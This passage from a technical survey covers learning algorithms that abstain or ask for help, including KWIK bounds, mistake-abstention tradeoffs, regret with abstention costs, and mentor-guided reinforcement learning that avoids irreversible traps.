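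This also gives a way to handle noise. The learner keeps every rule that fits the noisy observations reasonably well and abstains if two of these rules differ by more than ε on the new input. The number of abstentions is then at most on the order of the eluder dimension times the logarithm of the number of rules, divided by ε². For infinite classes, the bound uses the number of noticeably different rules instead. For noisy linear regression, this gives about n²/ε² abstentions, ignoring logarithmic factors, even against an adaptive adversary. With ten variables and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 instead of ten million. This is only an upper bound, and a dimension that gives the exact number of abstentions under noise would be a stronger result.

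Neural networks do badly by this measure. A common building block is the ReLU unit, which outputs w · x − b if that is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose w and x have length 1 and b = 1/2. The output is 1/2 if x points in the same direction as w, and zero if the two are at least 60 degrees apart. In 100 dimensions there are more than a million directions that are all at least 60 degrees from each other. If the adversary presents these one by one and every output is zero, w could still be any of the remaining directions, so the next output could be either 0 or 1/2. For any ε below 1/4, no single answer is within ε of both, so the learner has to abstain more than a million times to learn one unit.

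## Allowing a few mistakes to save many abstentions

A KWIK learner may need 1,023 abstentions to find the true threshold among 1,024, while a learner that always answers needs at most ten mistakes. Sayedi and colleagues studied learners between these extremes, which may make up to k mistakes over the whole run and should abstain as rarely as possible. As in KWIK learning, the true rule belongs to a known class of K rules, and an adversary picks every input. But here the learner sees the true label in every round, not only after abstaining.

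When k = 0, the learner gains nothing from seeing the label after it answers, because it answers only when all remaining rules agree. When k is larger, it needs these labels, because without them it could repeat the same mistake forever.

### Following the majority when a mistake would pay

Suppose the class has K = 1,000,000 rules and the learner may make one mistake. For each new input, the learner counts how many of the remaining rules give each label. If fewer than √K = 1,000 rules give the minority label, it answers with the majority label, and otherwise it abstains.

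Every abstention then eliminates at least 1,000 rules, so the learner abstains at most 1,000 times before its first mistake. A mistake eliminates the whole majority and leaves fewer than 1,000 rules. After that, the learner abstains whenever the remaining rules disagree, which adds at most 1,000 more abstentions. The total is at most 2,000 abstentions, compared with 999,999 for a learner that may never be wrong.

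The adversary can still make the majority wrong, so a large majority is no stronger evidence than in KWIK learning. The learner follows it because a mistake would eliminate every rule in that majority. With the four cat rules, the limit is √4 = 2. If the first unusual animal is a dachshund, three rules classify it as a cat and rule A does not, so the learner answers "cat". If rule A is true, this answer is wrong, but the mistake eliminates the other three rules.

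For k mistakes, the learner abstains when the minority has at least s = K^(k/(k+1)) rules. There are at most K/s = K^(1/(k+1)) abstentions before the first mistake, which leaves fewer than s rules and k − 1 permitted mistakes. The learner then recalculates its limit for the smaller class. Repeating the argument for each mistake gives a total of at most

(k + 1) · K^(1/(k+1))

With a million rules and k = 2, the limit starts at 10,000 and falls to 100 after the first mistake. The learner abstains at most 100 times in each of the three stages, so at most 300 times in total. With k = 5, the total is at most 60. A learner allowed 19 mistakes never has to abstain, because following the majority every time leads to at most log₂ K mistakes.

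Sayedi and colleagues compare this to the puzzle of finding the highest floor of a 100-storey building from which an egg survives a fall. With one egg, the solver has to go up floor by floor. With two, the solver can drop the first from floors 10, 20, 30 and so on until it breaks, then try the floors in between with the second, which takes at most 19 drops. Shrinking the steps on the way up (floors 14, 27, 39 and so on) reduces the maximum to 14. A broken egg corresponds to a mistake, and a learner allowed k mistakes has k + 1 eggs. Adjusting the limit after every input works like shrinking the steps, and reduces the bound for one mistake from 2√K to about √(2K), or 1,414 for a million rules.

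### Efficient algorithms for particular classes

The general algorithm has to track every remaining rule. For some classes, a learner can get a similar result with much less work. Suppose a valve must stay shut if any alarm from some unknown set is on. Rules of this form are *monotone disjunctions*, and n alarms allow 2ⁿ of them. The algorithm by Sayedi and colleagues only sorts the alarms into relevant, irrelevant and undecided:

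1. If a relevant alarm is on, answer "shut".
2. If every alarm that is on is irrelevant, answer "open".
3. Otherwise, if exactly one undecided alarm is on, abstain. The label shows whether that alarm is relevant.
4. If two or more undecided alarms are on, answer "shut". If this is wrong, all of them are irrelevant.

Each mistake settles at least two alarms and each abstention settles one, so with n alarms the learner makes at most n/2 mistakes, and if it makes M mistakes, it abstains at most n − 2M times. With ten alarms, it makes at most ten mistakes and abstentions combined, while a KWIK learner may need 1,023 abstentions. The learner that is allowed mistakes still answers "open" only when it is certain, so its only possible mistake is to keep the valve shut unnecessarily.

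A refinement that also stores pairs of alarms, at least one of which must be relevant, lowers the limit to n/3 mistakes, with at most 3n/2 − 3M abstentions. In *Learning Disjunctions*, Demaine and Zadimoghaddam (2013) gave an algorithm that makes at most εn mistakes for any fixed fraction ε, with abstentions that grow only in proportion to n. The constant of proportionality is (1/ε)^(2^O(1/ε)), which is enormous for small ε. They also proved that if any algorithm's mistakes grow more slowly than n/log n, its abstentions must grow faster than any polynomial in n.

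For linear separators, Sayedi and colleagues measure volume instead of counting rules. The separators that fit the labels so far form a region, and the learner samples random points from it to estimate how a new input would divide it. If one part is very small, the learner answers with the other part's label. Otherwise it abstains. The method requires every input to lie at least a minimum distance, the *margin*, from the true boundary. Without a margin, the adversary could keep choosing inputs closer to the boundary, as it does with thresholds. For inputs of length 1 in ten dimensions and a margin of 0.1, a learner that always answers makes about 50 mistakes. If it is allowed only ten, the bound on abstentions is on the order of 1,100, ignoring constant factors.

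### The extended Littlestone dimension

The bound (k + 1) · K^(1/(k+1)) depends only on the number of rules, so it can be far too high for an easy class and is useless for an infinite one. In *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions*, Zhang and Chaudhuri defined a quantity that gives the best possible result for each class.

It builds on the game tree behind the ordinary Littlestone dimension. Each node is an input, and its two branches are the two labels. Each path ends in a rule that fits all the labels along it. The adversary presents the input at the top, waits for the learner's answer, reveals the opposite label and follows that branch to the next input, so the learner makes a mistake at every node along the way. The Littlestone dimension is the greatest depth of such a tree whose paths all have the same length.

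If the learner can abstain, the adversary must also plan what to reveal after an abstention, so it marks one of the two branches at each node for that case. The *extended Littlestone dimension* for k mistakes is the largest m for which some tree has at least m steps on every path with at most k mistakes. Zhang and Chaudhuri proved that this is the smallest total of mistakes and abstentions that any deterministic learner with at most k mistakes can guarantee.

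For the four cat rules, the dimension is 3 when k = 0, the same as the KWIK bound, and 2 when k = 1. In the k = 1 case, the adversary starts with the lion, whose label leaves either A and D or B and C, and then presents an animal on which the remaining two rules disagree. The learner has to abstain or make a mistake on each animal, but no tree can force a third such round.

For each new input, the optimal learner considers "yes", "no" and "I don't know". For each option, it calculates the extended dimension of the rules that would remain in the worst case, with one fewer mistake allowed if the answer was wrong. It chooses the option with the lowest result. The dimension is usually hard to calculate, so this is more a definition of the best strategy than a practical algorithm.

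For any class of K rules, the extended dimension is at most the largest t for which the number of ways to choose at most k + 1 of t objects is no greater than K. For thresholds, it is exactly this number. With a million rules, this gives:

| Mistakes allowed | Bound on abstentions for any class | Best possible total of mistakes and abstentions for thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 999,999 | 999,999 |
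| 1 | 2,000 | 1,413 |
| 2 | 300 | 181 |
| 5 | 60 | 31 |
| 19 | 0 | 19 |

### Infinite classes and exceptions to the rule

If an infinite class has two labels, a learner allowed no mistakes (k = 0) cannot have a limit on its abstentions, because m labels can separate at most 2^m rules. The extended dimension shows how many mistakes the learner must be allowed for its abstentions to be finite. Suppose an unlimited supply of bank accounts contains at most three fraudulent ones. A learner allowed three mistakes can call every new account honest and never abstain. If it is allowed only two, the adversary can use up both mistakes and then present new accounts forever, and the learner has to abstain on every one.

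For thresholds of unlimited precision, no finite number of mistakes is enough. Learners can do better on such classes if most inputs are independent draws and an adversary only adds some others. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (2026) and *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (2026) study this setting, which a later section covers.

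Zhang and Chaudhuri also allowed the true rule to lie slightly outside the class, differing from some rule in the class on at most l inputs. As with the fraudulent accounts, any new input might be an exception. A learner allowed fewer than l mistakes can be forced to abstain endlessly, even if it makes random choices and the class contains only one rule, so that it knows everything except where the exceptions are.

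If the learner may make k ≥ l mistakes, the total of mistakes and abstentions is at most

e(k + 1) · K^(1/(k+1−l))

for a finite class, where e is about 2.72. For a million rules, three exceptions and five mistakes, this is about 1,630, compared with an abstention bound of 60 when there are no exceptions. With eight mistakes it falls to about 245. The learner needs to know l in advance, and the result is of little use if exceptions keep appearing for as long as the system runs.

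*Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) defines a related dimension for a program that checks a language model's reasoning step by step. The designer limits how many wrong steps the program may accept, and within that limit the program should make as few mistakes as possible overall. Rejecting a correct step is often less harmful than accepting a wrong one, because the model can try again. In the paper's examples, allowing the program to accept one more wrong step can prevent arbitrarily many unnecessary rejections. The designer therefore needs to choose the limit carefully, as with a learner that abstains.

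A learner can also express doubt by predicting a set of labels instead of one, as in *Ambiguous Online Learning* (2025), where each rule may permit more than one label for an input. The learner makes a mistake if the set omits the observed label or includes one that the true rule excludes, so predicting every label can still be a mistake.

### A price for each abstention

If labels are noisy, even the best rule keeps making mistakes, so a fixed limit on mistakes is unrealistic. The learner can instead try to do nearly as well as the best rule. Suppose N rules, called *experts*, each predict 0 or 1 in every round. With Chow's losses, 1 for an error and c for an abstention, the learner's *regret* is its expected total loss minus the number of errors that the best single expert makes. The labels can arise in any way.

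Without abstention, the best possible bound on regret after T rounds grows with √(T ln N). Neu and Zhivotovskiy (2020), in *Fast Rates for Online Prediction with Abstention*, proved that it stops growing with T if c is below 1/2 and the learner sees every label, including after it abstains:

regret ≤ ln N / (2(1 − 2c))

For 1,000 experts and a million rounds, the bound without abstention is about 1,860. With abstention, the bound is 173 when c = 0.49 and 17 when c = 0.4.

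The algorithm gives each expert a weight of e^(−η · errors so far), with η = 2(1 − 2c). If the label with more weight behind it has a share p of the total weight, the algorithm abstains with probability 2(1 − p) and otherwise predicts that label. It always answers when the experts are unanimous, always abstains when the weight is evenly split, and abstains with probability 60% when the split is 70% to 30%.

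A learner that cannot abstain could pick an expert at random according to weight and copy its prediction. With a 70/30 split, its expected loss is 0.3 if the majority is right and 0.7 if it is wrong. With c = 0.4, the abstaining algorithm's expected loss is 0.6 · 0.4 = 0.24 in the first case and 0.24 + 0.4 = 0.64 in the second, which is 0.06 less than the other learner's in both cases. The difference is largest when the experts are evenly split, which is also when the adversary can do the most harm to a learner that has to answer.

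The proof tracks the total weight of all experts, which starts at N. If a share r of the weight is on experts who turn out to be wrong, the total falls by a factor of 1 − r(1 − e^(−η)). It can never fall below the weight of the best expert, e^(−ηL) after L errors. This limits the sum of

−(1/η) ln(1 − r(1 − e^(−η)))

over all rounds to L + (ln N)/η. Because of the saving from abstention, the algorithm's expected loss in each round is no more than this expression, so its regret is at most (ln N)/η.

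Neu and Zhivotovskiy showed that no algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor when c is at least 1/4. They also showed that the learner must randomise, because if one expert always predicts 0 and another always 1, an adversary that can foresee the learner's choices can cause a regret of at least cT/2. For an infinite class with Littlestone dimension L, the bound is L ln(eT/L)/(2(1 − 2c)), which grows logarithmically with T.

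A learner with low regret can still give many wrong answers. If the best of 1,000 experts makes 50,000 errors in a million rounds, the bound for c = 0.4 allows the learner a total loss of 50,017, and nothing limits how much of that loss comes from errors.

### Labels that stay hidden

In the online setting of Cortes and colleagues, the learner sees the label only if it answers, and the experts may abstain too. When the learner abstains, every expert that also abstained has a known loss of c, but the other experts' losses are unknown. The algorithm corrects for the missing losses by giving more weight to losses it was unlikely to see. If it had a one in four chance of seeing an expert's loss, it counts that loss four times.

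The regret is then at most √(2(c² + 1)T ln N), or about 4,000 for 1,000 experts, a million rounds and c = 0.4. Part of the difference from 17 may arise because the best expert can now abstain too, which makes the comparison tougher. Neu and Zhivotovskiy say it is unclear whether a bound like theirs is possible in this setting.

In *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback*, Gangrade, Kag and colleagues (2021) assume the opposite, that the learner sees the label only if it abstains, as in KWIK learning. Their example is a battery-powered sensor that can classify an input itself or abstain by sending it to an accurate model on a server. Some inputs may be too hard for every rule the sensor has, so it may need to abstain regularly for as long as it runs. They therefore compare the learner with the rule in its class that abstains least among those that make no mistakes. They count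 the learner's mistakes separately from its *excess abstentions*, which are those beyond the number this rule makes.

Their algorithm keeps every rule that is consistent with the labels it has seen. If these rules disagree about an input, it abstains with a small probability p to see the label, and otherwise gives any answer that one of them predicts. Whenever it would follow a wrong rule, it has probability p of abstaining instead and discarding that rule, so each rule causes fewer than 1/p mistakes on average. With N rules and T rounds, the expected number of mistakes is therefore below N/p, and the expected number of excess abstentions is at most pT. For ten rules, a million rounds and p = 1%, these bounds are 1,000 mistakes and 10,000 excess abstentions. Lowering p to 0.1% changes them to 10,000 mistakes and 1,000 excess abstentions.

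In general, the learner can keep mistakes to the order of T^μ and excess abstentions to the order of T^(1−μ), for any μ between 0 and 1. Gangrade and colleagues proved that no algorithm can achieve better exponents, even when inputs and labels are independent draws. This guarantee is much weaker than that of Sayedi and colleagues, whose learner never makes more than k mistakes however long it runs. The difference arises because the labels are hidden and the best rule may itself have to abstain.

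Recent work often adds assumptions about the inputs or labels to handle hidden feedback. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Sampled* (2025), the learner either predicts or requests the label. With high probability, it must keep its error rate below a limit throughout the run, while requesting as few labels as possible. The analysis assumes that the inputs come from a distribution that meets a regularity condition. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) still assumes an adversary and bounds regret using exponential weights similar to those above.

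In *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*, an adversary chooses the inputs, but each label comes from a fixed distribution that depends only on the input. The learner sees feedback only on the option it chose. The paper argues that the reliability of a human or other expert has no clear meaning without a consistent source of correct labels. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, deferring only to obtain a label has another drawback, because it lengthens the experts' queue for later cases.

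## Using KWIK models to explore or to ask for help in reinforcement learning

In *reinforcement learning*, an agent learns from experience which actions bring the most reward. Theorists usually describe its surroundings as a *Markov decision process* (MDP). At each step the agent chooses an action, receives a reward, here between 0 and 1, and moves to a next state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. Its value is the expected total reward, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ for some discount factor γ slightly below 1. No value can exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 for γ = 0.99. If the agent knew all the rewards and probabilities, it could calculate the best policy. It can use KWIK learners to learn them, but it must still choose an action when they abstain.

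### Treating the unknown as the best possible

In the road network described earlier, an agent that relies on ordinary regression keeps taking a route of cost 13 because it wrongly estimates the cost of the alternative as 14. A KWIK learner abstains on the road whose cost it doesn't know. If the agent then assumes the lowest cost that road could have, its estimate for the alternative can't exceed the true cost of 12. It therefore tries the alternative, learns the missing cost and keeps taking that route.

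Brafman and Tennenholtz applied this kind of optimism to MDPs in 2002. Their algorithm, R-max, assumes that any action it hasn't yet tried often enough in a given state leads to the highest possible reward forever. KWIK-Rmax extends the idea to any model that a KWIK learner can learn:

1. Predict the reward and the next-state probabilities for every state and action.
2. Wherever a learner abstains, assume that the action leads to an imaginary state with the maximum reward at every step.
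3. Calculate the best policy for this model and take the action it recommends.
4. If a learner abstained on that action, give it the observed result.

The agent either earns a high reward or soon reaches a transition it doesn't know. A step is *poor* if the agent's policy at that step is worth over ε less than the best policy from the same state. If the agent is unlikely to reach an unknown transition in the next 1/(1 − γ) steps or so, its model is accurate wherever it is likely to go, so its policy is worth about as much as the model predicts. That prediction is optimistic, so it is at least about as high as the best policy's value, and the step isn't poor.

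At a poor step, the agent must therefore have a probability of at least about ε(1 − γ) of soon reaching an unknown transition, because nothing that happens there can change the total reward by more than 1/(1 − γ). Each such visit uses up one abstention. If B_T and B_R are the KWIK bounds for transitions and rewards, the number of poor steps is, with high probability, at most of the order of

(B_T + B_R) / (ε(1 − γ)²)

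ignoring logarithmic factors. The transition learner needs a tolerance of about ε(1 − γ)² and the reward learner one of about ε(1 − γ), because small errors in the model accumulate over many steps. With 1,000 abstentions, γ = 0.99 and ε = 10, a tenth of the maximum value, the formula gives a million poor steps. They can come at any time.

A learner that was accurate only on average would not be enough for this proof, because it could be wrong on exactly the transitions a new plan relies on.

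Combining the formula with KWIK bounds from the earlier section gives the following orders of magnitude, again without logarithmic factors:

| Model | Abstentions | Poor steps |
|---|---|---|
| Table with S states and A actions | S²A / (ε²(1 − γ)⁴) | S²A / (ε³(1 − γ)⁶) |
| n yes/no variables, each depending on D variables and one of A actions | n³2^D A / (ε²(1 − γ)⁴) | n³2^D A / (ε³(1 − γ)⁶) |
| Known transitions, noisy reward linear in n features | n³ / (ε⁴(1 − γ)⁴) | n³ / (ε⁵(1 − γ)⁶) |

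The second row describes a *factored* model. For the ring of eight computers mentioned earlier, a table would hold 256 · 256 = 65,536 transition probabilities for each action. The factored model needs 64, because each computer's next state depends only on its own current state and those of its two neighbours. The agent still has to plan over all 256 states, and with more variables planning can take exponential time even when learning doesn't.

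Walsh and colleagues used their regression learner for factored problems in which the agent sees only the sum of several rewards. They tested six reward learners on a simulated stock market with three sectors of two stocks each, in 20 runs of 250 steps. Two optimistic versions of their learner found good policies fastest. An older KWIK regression learner and ordinary regression without exploration took longer, and a table of separate rewards took far longer. Regression with occasional random actions failed to find the correct model. These runs are much too short to test the theoretical bound. But random exploration did worse than no exploration, which suggests that it matters where an agent explores.

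### When the agent cannot undo an action

KWIK-Rmax deliberately tries actions whose outcomes it can't yet predict, which is unsafe if some actions are irreversible. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, calls a state a *trap* if entering it causes a loss that the agent can never make up. In a simple case similar to hers, action a gives a reward of 0.9 at every step, while action b leads to a trap where the reward is always 0. With γ = 0.99, always choosing a is worth 90. KWIK-Rmax assumes that the untried action b is worth 100, so it takes b and gets no reward from then on.

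Entering the trap counts as one poor step, so it doesn't violate the bound on poor steps. The bound compares the agent's policy with the best policy from its current state, and inside the trap all policies are equally bad.

A better exploration rule cannot solve this problem. If the effects of a and b might be swapped, an agent without further information cannot tell which action is safe, so it must do badly in at least one of the two cases. Kosoy notes that most theoretical guarantees avoid this difficulty by assuming that there are no traps or by dividing the run into episodes, so that earlier mistakes no longer count. Neither assumption suits surgery or spacecraft control unless a simulation captures every relevant detail.

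### A teacher who demonstrates

Exploration can be impractical even when it isn't dangerous. In *Blending Autonomous Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning*, Walsh, Hewlett and Morrison give the example of a combination lock with n binary switches. An agent may need 2ⁿ attempts to open it, over a million for 20 switches, but a teacher can show it the right setting in one demonstration. The rule for opening the lock is a conjunction, and KWIK learners can't learn conjunctions efficiently.

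In an earlier framework from 2010, the agent acts for an episode, after which a teacher may demonstrate a better policy from the same starting state. The agent uses mistake-bound learners, which predict "this action will not work" when the data are incomplete. An agent that relied on such predictions alone might never try the right combination, but the demonstrations provide the missing examples. The agent does significantly worse than the teacher in only polynomially many episodes. But it never explores, so the teacher may have to demonstrate every action in every state, even in a small problem that KWIK-Rmax could learn without help.

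Walsh and colleagues reduced the teacher's work by using learners that may abstain and make a limited number of mistakes, like those of Sayedi and colleagues. The agent is optimistic about situations where its learner abstains and explores them, but it trusts every prediction, including the mistaken ones. Before each episode, it tells the teacher what value it expects to achieve. In the simplest version, the teacher demonstrates only if that value is more than ε/2 below the value of the teacher's policy.

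Suppose the teacher's policy is worth 10 and ε = 2. If the agent expects its own policy to be worth 8.5, the teacher demonstrates. The agent has chosen the best policy according to its model, so the teacher's policy must be worth 8.5 or less according to that model. The model is therefore wrong about something that the demonstration is likely to reveal. If the agent expects 12, the teacher does nothing, even if the agent's policy is worth only 3, because the agent will discover its error when it acts.

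The number of demonstrations is polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ, 1/(1 − γ) and the number of *pessimistic* mistakes, which make the model undervalue some policy. Between demonstrations, the number of steps on which the agent does significantly worse than the teacher is also polynomial. The teacher may give some demonstrations to an agent that is already doing well, because the teacher knows only how well the agent expects to do.

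In a test with simulated blocks, the agent had to build a stack using some actions that worked 80% of the time and others that worked 20% of the time. It knew what each action did when it worked, but not how likely the action was to work or what conditions it required. Walsh and colleagues report that the agent needed demonstrations only to learn the conditions, and learned the probabilities by itself.

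This division of labour saves the teacher's time but doesn't prevent harm. The teacher leaves an overconfident agent to make its own mistakes, and the analysis assumes that the agent can start again after each episode.

### An advisor who never enters a trap

Kosoy's agent has only one run and must avoid traps from the start. At each step it either chooses an action itself or lets an advisor choose. When it delegates, it observes the advisor's action and continues from the resulting state. The advisor must never take an action that destroys long-term value, and in every state it must take an optimal action with probability greater than some ε. The agent starts with a finite list of N hypotheses, one of which must be true. Each hypothesis describes both the environment and the advisor's behaviour.

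The agent works in intervals, and at the start of each it samples a hypothesis according to its current probabilities. It follows the optimal policy for that hypothesis, but delegates to the advisor whenever some remaining hypothesis implies that the advisor would never take the action that policy chooses. After each step it updates the probabilities and discards hypotheses that have become very unlikely.

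In the earlier example there are two hypotheses, one for each action that might lead to the trap. The advisor would never take the action that leads to the trap, and each action does so under one of the hypotheses, so the agent delegates regardless of which action it prefers. When the advisor chooses a, the agent rules out the hypothesis that a is the dangerous action and chooses a from then on, so it needs to ask for help only once.

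More generally, the agent delegates only when two of its remaining hypotheses differ on which actions the advisor might take. If the hypothesis it drew is true, the advisor takes the action they differ on with probability at least ε, and seeing that action rules out the other hypothesis. Each delegation is therefore informative, but the agent may need many if ε is small.

Kosoy measures regret as the difference between the value the agent achieves and the best possible value from the starting state, divided by the maximum value. This counts the full loss from entering a trap. As γ approaches 1, regret is at most of the order of (1 − γ)^(1/4), and with high probability the number of delegations is of the order of (1 − γ)^(−1/4). For γ = 1 − 10⁻⁸, which corresponds to planning about a hundred million steps ahead, these terms are 1% and 100. But both bounds also contain the factor N^(3/2), where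 N is the number of hypotheses, and factors for the number of actions and the advisor's ε. With ten hypotheses, N^(3/2) is about 32, which raises the regret bound to about 32% before the other factors are included.

The agent can eventually do much better than its advisor. If every action is safe, even an advisor who chooses at random meets the conditions, and the agent still learns to act almost optimally. Kosoy proved these results only for finite numbers of hypotheses, states and actions, and didn't test the algorithm in experiments.

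### Preparing for the worst plausible world

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, replaced R-max's optimism about the unknown with pessimism. Their idealised agent considers a set of plausible world models and chooses the policy with the highest value under the least favourable one. A larger set makes the agent more cautious. Because the agent avoids anything unfamiliar, it is allowed to hand control to a mentor at any step.

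Cohen and Hutter studied an agent that can defer to a mentor. They proved that, given an assumption about the class of models, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will with high probability never cause certain kinds of unprecedented event, even if its designers don't specify those events precisely. In the long run, the agent's policy is at least as valuable as the mentor's, and the probability that the agent defers to the mentor falls to zero.

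Like Kosoy's agent, this one maintains a probability for each possible model. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, note that such Bayesian methods require a set of models that includes the true world or a good approximation to it, and an agent that can calculate or approximate the probabilities. A finite list of possible worlds meets both requirements, but they consider it unrealistic for many applications.

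### Asking when an input is unfamiliar

Plaut and colleagues replaced the list of worlds with a measure of distance. In their setting, an agent receives T inputs one after another, each described by n numbers, and either chooses an action or asks a mentor. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the product of these probabilities over all T steps is the chance of avoiding catastrophe for the whole run. The agent never observes these probabilities and learns only which action the mentor takes when it asks.

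They assume *local generalization*, which means an action the mentor chose for one input is almost as safe for a similar input. Using the mentor's action for input x′ on input x, instead of the mentor's action for x, changes the probability of avoiding catastrophe by at most a constant L times the distance between the two inputs.

This assumption alone is not enough. Plaut and colleagues proved that if the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complex, any agent that asks for help on a vanishing share of inputs is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case. This holds even when the inputs are independent draws between 0 and 1 and the agent knows them all in advance.

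To see why, suppose L = 1 and the interval is divided into 10,000 equal sections. The agent has two actions, and each section has its own safe one. The other action causes catastrophe with probability 1 in 20,000 at the centre of a section, falling to zero at the edges, so the average is 1 in 40,000. Over a million inputs, an agent that asks 1,000 questions gets no information about at least 9,000 sections. It has to guess there, and will choose the wrong action about 450,000 times. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about e^(−11.25), or one in 77,000, while the mentor is never at risk.

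The agent can succeed if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class of limited complexity. A finite Littlestone dimension is enough when an adversary chooses the inputs. A finite VC dimension is enough when the adversary can choose only the distribution of each input and can't concentrate it too heavily on any small region. Thresholds, for example, have finite VC dimension but infinite Littlestone dimension.

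The algorithm uses an ordinary online learner to predict the mentor's action, and occasionally asks the mentor at random to keep the number of wrong predictions low. Before acting on a prediction, the agent compares the current input with earlier ones where it asked for help because the input was unfamiliar and the mentor chose the predicted action. If none is close enough, it asks the mentor again. Any mistake it still makes is therefore on an input close to one where the mentor chose the same action. With L = 1 and a distance limit of 0.00001, a thousand mistakes add at most one percentage point to the probability of catastrophe.

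Unlike a KWIK learner, this agent may make mistakes as long as their combined harm is small. Over T rounds with n-dimensional inputs, the agent's chance of catastrophe exceeds the mentor's by at most T^(−1/(2n+1)), and it asks at most T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) questions, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. With one-dimensional inputs and a million rounds, these bounds are 1 percentage point and 100,000 questions.

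The bound on harm only compares the agent with its mentor, so if the mentor is likely to cause a catastrophe, the agent may be too. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid applications that have no sufficiently safe mentor.

### From single decisions to irreversible plans

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, answered a question from the 2024 paper by proving that an agent can also earn nearly as much reward as its mentor in a single run of an MDP with irreversible actions. The result holds even with infinitely many states. They compare the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned in a separate run from the same starting state, so an agent that enters a trap on the first step falls further behind the mentor on every later step. They note that the reward guarantees of Cohen and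 Hutter, like those of most earlier work on asking for help, instead take the agent's past errors as given.

The algorithm is much the same as before, but local generalization now applies to the next-state probabilities. If the agent uses the mentor's action from a similar state, the distribution of next states changes by at most L times the distance between the two states. The proof adds up these changes over the whole run. If they sum to 1%, the agent's states have nearly the same distribution as the mentor's, and the difference reduces total reward by at most about 1% of T. The mistaken actions themselves add a smaller loss.

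Without constants and logarithmic factors, the lost reward and the number of questions are both at most of the order of T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Both therefore become negligible as a share of T, but very slowly if states have many dimensions. For a million steps, the bounds are:

| Dimensions of the state | Questions, as a share of steps |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3% |
| 10 | 53% |
| 100 | 93% |

The agent may also lose the same percentages of the maximum reward. Reducing them to 1% in ten dimensions would take 10⁴⁴ steps. The exponent comes from the number of questions needed to cover an n-dimensional space, because the agent can trust a prediction only near a state where it has already asked.

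Unlike Kosoy's agent, this one learns only by predicting the mentor's actions and doesn't use rewards, so it isn't guaranteed to surpass a mediocre mentor. But its guarantee relative to the mentor holds even if the mentor is suboptimal or unsafe, and the agent doesn't need a list of possible worlds.

### Larger models

Plaut and colleagues say their 2025 algorithm isn't ready for practical use, and their main results are theorems rather than experiments. The agent must know the class that contains the mentor's policy and fully observe the state. If the class is infinite, the agent must also construct a finite approximation, which takes a lot of computation. They suggest that starting with a set of recorded examples could greatly reduce the number of questions, since the agent would no longer have to cover the whole space by asking.

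The measure of distance may be harder to supply. In an example from Plaut and colleagues, spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm on an X-ray usually carry a similar risk of cancer, but if the risk rose sharply above 3 mm, a measure based on size alone would wrongly treat them as similar. The agent needs accurate distances to its earlier questions, though not an explicit description of the right features. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has yet built. If the detector misses an unfamiliar state, the agent follows its own prediction there, and the limit on the harm from a mistake no longer applies.

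Optimistic exploration has a different problem with large models. KWIK-Rmax needs a KWIK bound, and as the eluder dimension shows, even a single unit of a neural network can require over a million abstentions. Engineers can use an approximate model instead, but the true transitions may then lie outside the hypothesis class, a case the next section covers. Some robots that ask for help use a threshold set on held-out data, as a later section describes.

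Every agent in this section that avoids irreversible harm relies on a mentor or advisor. Plaut and colleagues suggest that an agent without one might learn from bad but non-catastrophic experiences, as a person who has had food poisoning becomes more careful about food. Their current model doesn't allow this, because the agent learns nothing from the consequences of its actions.

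## When the true rule is not in the hypothesis class

Suppose a learner assumes that y = mx + b for some unknown m and b. The true relation is not exactly linear, but each true output is within 0.05 of x. The learner abstains at x = 0 and observes 0.05, then abstains at x = 0.01 and observes −0.04. The only line through both points has slope −9, so KWIK linear regression treats every further output as known. At x = 1 it predicts −8.95, while the true output is between 0.95 and 1.05.

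The learner has applied its algorithm correctly. To predict the output at 1, it takes 100 times the output at 0.01 and subtracts 99 times the output at 0, which would be exact for a straight line. Here it also multiplies the two deviations of 0.05 from y = x by 100 and 99, and they add up to 199 · 0.05 = 9.95.

The version space contains a single line, so there is no disagreement within it. Unanimity guarantees a right answer only in the realizable case. If the true rule was never in the class, the remaining hypotheses can all agree and still be wrong. In its talk, MIRI calls the realizability assumption one of the main problems with KWIK learning. Each hypothesis has to be small enough for the learner to store, so none of them will be a complete model of the actual universe.

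### Errors that leave no trace

If a label contradicts every remaining rule, the version space becomes empty, which shows that the learner's assumption was false. But a KWIK learner sees labels only when it abstains, and those labels may never rule out every remaining rule. In noise-free linear regression, it abstains only on inputs that are not linear combinations of stored ones, and for those inputs, some linear function fits the stored data whatever the output is. With two labels, the enumeration algorithm abstains only when the remaining rules disagree, so at least one rule survives whichever label arrives.

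A fixed training set can reveal that the true rule is outside the hypothesis class, but this may take many examples if the exceptions are rare. Suppose inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, and the true label is 1 from 0.5 upwards and also between 0.30 and 0.31. No threshold fits this rule. The consistent selective strategy can detect this only if a training example falls between 0.30 and 0.31, and there is a 37% chance that none of the first 100 does. In that case, the strategy almost certainly answers 0 throughout that interval, because the thresholds that fit the data lie close to 0.5.

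The PAC guarantee is less affected. A rule with a high error rate is unlikely to fit many independent examples, whether or not another rule in the class is perfect. So if a learner finds a rule in a finite class that fits enough examples, it can still conclude that the rule is probably right about most inputs from the same source. It can't conclude that all its unanimous answers are right, and an adversary could present only inputs between 0.30 and 0.31.

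### Allowing for a known amount of misfit

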